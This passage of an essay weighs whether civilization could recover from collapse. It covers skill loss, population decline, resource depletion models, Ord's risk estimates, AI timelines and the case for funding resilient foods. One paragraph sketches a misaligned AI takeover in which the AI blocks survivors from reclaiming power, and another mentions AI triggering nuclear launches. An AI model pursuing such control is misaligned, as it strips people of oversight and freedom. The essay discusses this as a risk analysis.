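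The Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield reaches a similar overall conclusion. Summarizing his chapter in the book *How Worlds Collapse* in a comment on Happier World's *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, he said that extinction following a collapse and unrecoverable collapse are both unlikely. These writers did not work independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Rodriguez drew heavily on conversations with Dartnell and Belfield, and MacAskill advised her on the project. She and Dartnell then contributed to MacAskill's book, which also cites Belfield's chapter.

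### Fewer people, fewer skills

A small population would slow recovery even with plenty of coal. In the simple model MacAskill described to Patel, progress depends on the number of people and the share of them who do research. Survivors would mostly be copying old designs, which takes fewer people than inventing, but they would still have to adapt those designs to whatever materials they had.

Survivors might also lose skills. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia about 12,000 years ago. Its people had made tools as complex as those on the mainland, but they gradually made fewer bone tools and by about 3,500 years ago had none. They also stopped eating fish, and when Captain Cook's men offered them some in 1777, they reacted with disgust. Joseph Henrich's explanation is that most pupils end up slightly less skilled than their teacher, and a skill survives because a few end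 up better. A large population nearly always has a few pupils who surpass their teacher, but a small one may go a generation without any. Researchers call the resulting loss of skills the Tasmania effect.

Rodriguez's survival study counted many separate groups as a protection, but a group of 10,000 with no outside contact is poorly suited to preserving the skills of machinists or chemists. Rodriguez expects some loss of skills while numbers are low, especially those learned by practice. She thinks population growth would then reverse the loss, and she expects faster growth than in early history because survivors would know about handwashing, clean water and oral rehydration.

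Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, and separately Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, argue in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) that the population would not necessarily recover after a collapse. Population growth depends on how many children people have, and people might not have more just because there were fewer people in the world. If 80 million survivors grew by 1% a year, they would pass a billion in about 250 years. At 0.04%, the average rate between 10,000 BC and AD 1700, it would take over 6,000 years. If each generation were a fifth smaller than the last, fewer than 9 million people would be left after ten generations.

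One of Rodriguez's commenters raised the same worry, pointing out that many people today have too few children to replace themselves. Another answered that the problem would solve itself, because each generation would include more of the people who have the most children and more of the cultures that encourage this. The first commenter agreed but said that the time this takes would still lengthen the recovery.

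Low birth rates also seem unlikely to outlast a collapse for long. In the population forecast MacAskill considers the best available, fertility falls as girls' education and access to contraception improve, and survivors would lose much of both. The danger may come later, when a partly rebuilt society has schools and clinics again and people start having smaller families. MacAskill, writing about stagnation rather than collapse, notes that a larger population might take hundreds of years to make a country richer through new inventions, so parents and governments would need another reason to want more children, such as religion.

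## Dangers after recovery, and the comparison with AI risk

Most writers on collapse say little about the last step, in which a rebuilt civilization must avoid destroying itself with nuclear weapons or engineered viruses. A 95% chance of recovery limits the expected loss to 5% of humanity's future only if the second industrial civilization's prospects are as good as the first's.

A recovered civilization's prospects could look worse because the collapse would be evidence that industrial civilizations are fragile, and because the first civilization would have used up resources that the second one needs.

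### What a first collapse would reveal

MacAskill works through the matter of fragility in the end notes to *What We Owe The Future*. Suppose someone puts the chance of a collapse in the century after reaching today's technology at about 5%. That person is probably unsure how dangerous such a century is. In MacAskill's example, they are 90% confident that the world is fairly safe, with a 1% chance of collapse, and 10% confident that it is dangerous, with a 40% chance. Overall, the chance is

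0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%

Four of those 4.9 percentage points come from the dangerous world, so a collapse would be strong evidence of living in it. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, the probability of the dangerous world rises from 10% to 4/4.9, or about 82%. Once civilization has recovered, the chance of a second collapse is

0.18 × 1% + 0.82 × 40% ≈ 33%

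MacAskill chose extreme figures to illustrate the point, and says more realistic ones would produce a smaller change. The size of the change depends on how uncertain the person was at the start. If m is the average chance of collapse and v is its variance (how widely the possible values spread around the average), the chance of a second collapse after a first is m + v/m. A beta distribution with parameters 1 and 19, which spreads the uncertainty smoothly around the same 5% average, gives about 10% instead of 33%.

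In this example the collapse doesn't cause the extra danger. If the world is the dangerous kind, it was dangerous before the collapse too, and a civilization that had narrowly escaped collapse would face the same 40% chance in the next century. Ord makes a similar distinction about climate change in his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*. Cutting emissions lowered the risk, whereas better estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide showed that the risk had been lower than people feared. The 33% is therefore a reason for pessimism about a rebuilt civilization, but it doesn't measure the harm done by the collapse. Showing that the collapse did lasting damage requires showing that it left the second civilization worse placed than the first would have been without the collapse.

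### Using up the easy resources

In *fruit picking as an existential risk* (October 2025), the EA Forum writer Arepo imagines a civilization that lives on the apples of a very tall tree and builds longer ladders as it strips the lower branches. If the civilization collapses and has to start again with short ladders, the apples within reach are already gone. The apples represent resources such as fossil fuels, phosphorus and rich metal ores.

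Arepo applies this to the "time of perils", the period in which a civilization can destroy itself but has not yet made itself safe. Let r be the annual chance of a collapse and N the number of years until safety. Then

P(success) = (1 − r)^N

Success here means spreading to other stars and staying there, a much harder goal than recovery. Arepo dates the start of our own time of perils to 1945 and, in the most optimistic case, assumes it lasts 120 years. Arepo reached that figure half-jokingly, by doubling Elon Musk's estimate of the time needed for a Mars colony. That leaves 40 years. At an annual risk of 0.1%, the chance of getting through them is 0.999^40, or 96%.

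A second civilization would have to go through the whole time of perils again, and scarcer resources would slow it down. If everything took sixteen times as long, this period would last 1,920 years and the civilization's chance of success would be 15%. A drop from 96% to 15% would remove about 85% of humanity's prospects, so the collapse would be about 85% as bad as extinction.

The sixteenfold slowdown is a guess. Arepo based it loosely on estimates of how much energy different sources return for the energy spent to obtain them, and says it is hard to estimate the slowdown even to within orders of magnitude. The essay also gives results for milder slowdowns. The table below uses the same model with an annual risk of 0.1%, and adds a case with no slowdown and the effect of third and later attempts. It assumes that people always rebuild and that each further collapse multiplies the slowdown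 again.

| Slowdown after each collapse | Second civilization's years of danger | Its chance of success | Cost of the collapse relative to extinction, next attempt only | The same, counting all later attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 89% | 8% | about 0% |
| 1.4 times | 170 | 84% | 12% | under 1% |
| 4 times | 480 | 62% | 36% | 32% |
| 16 times | 1,920 | 15% | 85% | 85% |

If the slowdown is mild, the second, third and fourth attempts are each likely to succeed, so a collapse barely lowers the chance of eventual success. A sixteenfold slowdown would make the third attempt last over 30,000 years, with almost no chance of success. The model therefore supports Arepo's conclusion only if depletion slows progress a great deal or the annual risk is well above 0.1%. At an annual risk of 0.3%, the fourfold slowdown is enough to make a collapse about three-quarters as bad as extinction.

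Arepo gets annual risks of 0.1% and 0.3% by adding up published estimates for nuclear war, pandemics and AI, and also tries 1.6%, based mainly on close calls. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "between 1 in 3 and even". In the same crisis, one of three officers on a Soviet submarine refused to approve a nuclear launch. Later, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov declined to report an apparent American attack. Arepo gives each episode rough odds and calculates that we had only a 35% chance of avoiding nuclear war for 80 years. That implies a risk of 1.3% a year, which Arepo raises to 1.6% to allow for other near misses and dangers. This may count some of the risk twice, since the submarine was part of the crisis that Kennedy was judging. At 1.6% a year, our own civilization has only a 52% chance of getting through the next forty years, and a second one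 with the mildest slowdown has a 6% chance of getting through the same stage.

The assumption that r stays constant matters as much as its starting value. If the annual risk instead began at 0.1% and halved every century as people built better treaties and institutions, the chance of success would never fall below 86%, even if safety took 1,920 years to reach. A civilization that develops slowly faces the risk of war for longer, but it can also use that time to learn how to prevent war. Arepo's pessimism makes most sense if safety depends on technology, such as self-sufficient settlements on other planets, because depletion would delay that technology.

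### Dickens's objections and the dispute over scrap

Michael Dickens, replying to Arepo on the forum, thought the question worth exploring but objected that the apple tree parable illustrates the difficulty of recovery rather than what happens afterwards. Missing low branches make it harder to rebuild the ladders, he wrote, but a civilization that has rebuilt them is fine. Arepo agreed and said a revised essay might fix this.

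Dickens also thought the prose and the equation make different arguments. The prose is about resources running out, whereas the equation shows that a higher annual risk leads to more collapses before anyone reaches the stars. Arepo answered that the second argument is closer to the main thesis, and that depletion could be part of it by making recovery harder or by slowing progress beyond today's technology. The slowdown factor connects the two arguments, but Arepo gives little evidence for the connection. Without easily mined coal, survivors might need centuries longer to get back to steel and electricity, but it doesn't follow that a society that already has nuclear reactors and solar panels would then advance at a sixteenth of our speed.

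Leftover materials could offset some of the depletion. According to Arepo, Rodriguez and the researcher Carl Shulman have suggested informally that later civilizations might have it at least as easy as ours did, because we have left so much refined metal. Arepo replies that this is a one-time benefit, while depletion gets worse with every collapse. Collecting scrap over hundreds of miles may also cost more than digging ore from one mine beside a railway. If recycling loses 5% of the metal each time, half is gone after about 13 rounds, or 130 years if people recycle it every decade.

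Arepo also expects much of our metal to have corroded into scattered particles within about 500 years, but the evidence for that is thin. The passage Arepo quotes from Alan Weisman's *The World Without Us* describes aluminium dishwasher parts and stainless steel pans still lying among the trees after 500 years, and Dartnell thinks even badly corroded metal would make rich ore. Scrap probably gives the second civilization a real advantage in metals, but it can't replace burned coal, and it would help a fifth civilization much less than a second. Dickens thought depletion probably outweighs salvage, though he was not confident and doubted that anyone understands the question well.

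Arepo's earlier and more detailed *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* suggests that if humanity gets only a few attempts because each one uses up resources, a nuclear war that destroys materials is worse than a pandemic that kills as many people but leaves the materials in place.

### The case for putting AI first

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours), 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. He meant these figures to show "the right order of magnitude", according to a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*. When he revisited them in 2024, he gave no new numbers, saying that none had moved very far. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, while nuclear risk had risen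 with the war in Ukraine and the likely end of the last American–Russian arms treaty. He saw large changes for pandemics and AI, but no clear direction.

Most of the hundredfold gap in existential risk between AI and nuclear war presumably comes from what happens after the disaster. The existential risk from any hazard is the chance that it strikes multiplied by the chance that humanity never gets a good future afterwards. A nuclear winter ends within about a decade, and then survivors can plant crops and start again. A misaligned AI that had taken control would still be there and would presumably stop anyone who tried to take power back, so even if millions of people survived, they would not be free to rebuild. So if recovery from war is likely, it makes sense to worry more about AI even if a nuclear war is more likely to happen.

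Ord's figure for nuclear war depends heavily on this reasoning. He said in 2024 that he had not rated the risk higher partly because there was no known scientific pathway from all-out war with current arsenals to extinction, "nor a solid story about how it could permanently end civilisation". He added that the arsenals would probably grow, perhaps by a lot.

Other researchers think the lasting damage would be far greater. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey in which researchers on global catastrophes estimated, on average, that a full-scale nuclear war would reduce the value of humanity's long-term future by 42%. Sandberg's own estimate averaged 7%. The paper's average annual chances of such a war, about 0.5% to 0.6%, would add up to roughly 40–45% over a century. The expected loss over that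 century is then about 19% of the long-term future's value using the survey's estimate and 3% using Sandberg's, compared with Ord's 0.1%.

The survey deserves little weight because it went to 32 people, only a quarter of them replied, and two of those had co-written the paper. The comparison with Ord is also rough, since the loss could include worse values or a more authoritarian world as well as a permanent collapse. Even so, Sandberg's estimate is nearly thirty times Ord's, and most of the gap comes from an untestable judgement about the aftermath.

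### Replies to the case for AI

Arepo offers several replies. If recovery restores only part of humanity's prospects, a recoverable catastrophe is closer in seriousness to an AI takeover than Ord's figures suggest. An AI failure might also cause a collapse without killing everyone, for example by setting off a nuclear launch or shutting down communications, so preparing for collapse would also prepare for that kind of AI failure. And AI that does what its makers want might only speed up ordinary life, including its wars and weapons programmes, so civilization would still face other dangers.

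Dickens doubted that any of this would put other catastrophes ahead of AI, and asked for an explicit model. Arepo wanted one too but offered only a rough calculation. If the annual risk of a catastrophe short of extinction is 1–2%, the risk over twenty years is about 18–33%. If such a catastrophe cut the chance of eventual success by a tenth, the expected loss would be 2–3% of humanity's prospects. Arepo's sixteenfold example gives a similar answer, since a 0.1% annual risk adds up to 2% over twenty years, and 85% of that is 1.7%. These figures are large enough to take seriously. They are well below Ord's 10% for AI, though his estimate covers a century, and they don't support Arepo's proposal to treat recoverable catastrophes as almost as urgent as extinction.

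A civilization that recovered from a collapse would still face the danger from AI, because it would eventually develop AI and have to control it with whatever safety research had survived. Denkenberger and colleagues mention a worse possibility, in which a catastrophe leaves people with harsher values and AI then makes those values permanent.

### How soon AI might settle the question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every human task at least as well as people can. Arepo concedes that the essay is irrelevant to anyone who believes AGI will arrive in not much more than a decade, kill everyone if it goes wrong, and solve all our other problems if it goes well. The claim about timing now looks much stronger than it did when Arepo wrote.

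Forecasters at the AI Futures Project sharply shortened their timelines in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI itself.

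In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that forecasts have moved too far. He points out that METR measured the automation of AI research, and that superhuman skill at AI research may not carry over to fields where data is hard to collect. He also suspects that Anthropic's researchers overstate how much AI helps them, because OpenAI researchers' answers to a differently worded question imply a speed-up of about 1.3 times, far below the 7 times he had earlier assumed for Anthropic. These are good reasons to doubt that superintelligence will arrive in 2027, but much weaker reasons to doubt that AGI will arrive by the mid-2030s, which is all that Arepo's first condition requires. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 (Mowshowitz 2026, *Quickly, There’s No Time*), although many sceptics remain.

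If advanced AI arrives soon, there is less time for another catastrophe to happen first. At an annual collapse risk of 0.3%, the chance of a collapse is 11% over forty years, 3% over ten and under 1% over three. At Arepo's highest annual figure, 1.6%, the chance over three years is still about 5%.

The forecasts are much weaker evidence for the other two claims. An early arrival date does not show that a failure would kill everyone or that a success would end the risk of war. The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. Yet Lifland and colleagues call for a pause or a substantial slowdown, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments took that advice, the world would spend more years exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics before AI could help with either. Anyone who wants a long pause therefore has an extra reason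 to care about surviving and recovering from a collapse.

### Where the next dollar does most good

Even if AI is the larger danger, the next dollar may do more good on a small, neglected problem that is cheaper to reduce. Denkenberger and colleagues compared AI safety with research on resilient foods, which people could produce with little or no sunlight during a nuclear winter. Examples include mushrooms, seaweed and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas.

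They multiplied the yearly chance of a food catastrophe by the share of the long-term future it would destroy and by the share of that loss that preparation could prevent. For nuclear war, they assumed about $100 million of preparation would prevent 20–30% of the loss. For AI, they assumed doubling all the safety work would avert about 3% of the bad outcomes, and they treated an AI catastrophe as permanent. They ran one version with survey answers and another with Sandberg's estimates.

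| | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the next dollar for resilient foods does more good than one for AI safety | 98% | 99% |
| The same for the 100 millionth dollar | 84% | 93% |
| Average advantage of the next dollar | 400 times | 100 times |
| Average advantage of the 100 millionth dollar | 6 times | 3 times |

Resilient foods do so well in the comparison with AI safety partly because people had spent less than $1 million directly on preparing them for a catastrophe, while the AI safety estimate starts after $3 billion of spending. The authors themselves work on resilient foods, though two of the four have also published on AI safety.

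The result depends on how soon AGI arrives. Preparation stays useful for about 20 years in the survey version and 75 in Sandberg's, but the authors acknowledge that AGI would shorten this period by either destroying humanity or providing far better ways to cope. If AGI arrived in five years, the benefit in Sandberg's version would shrink about fifteenfold. With everything else unchanged, the next dollar for resilient foods would still do about seven times as much good as one for AI safety, but the 100 millionth would do a fifth as much. In the survey version, the benefit would shrink fourfold, and even the 100 millionth dollar would still do slightly more good than one for AI safety. These adjustments are rough because shorter timelines would also change the value of AI safety work.

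Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term Cost-effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, made a similar comparison for disasters that knock out electricity and industry. They found a 50–88% probability that spending about $40 million on planning for these disasters would do more good per dollar than spending on AI safety. In a version on the EA Forum, Denkenberger and colleagues still wrote that AI safety was more important overall and should receive more money in total.
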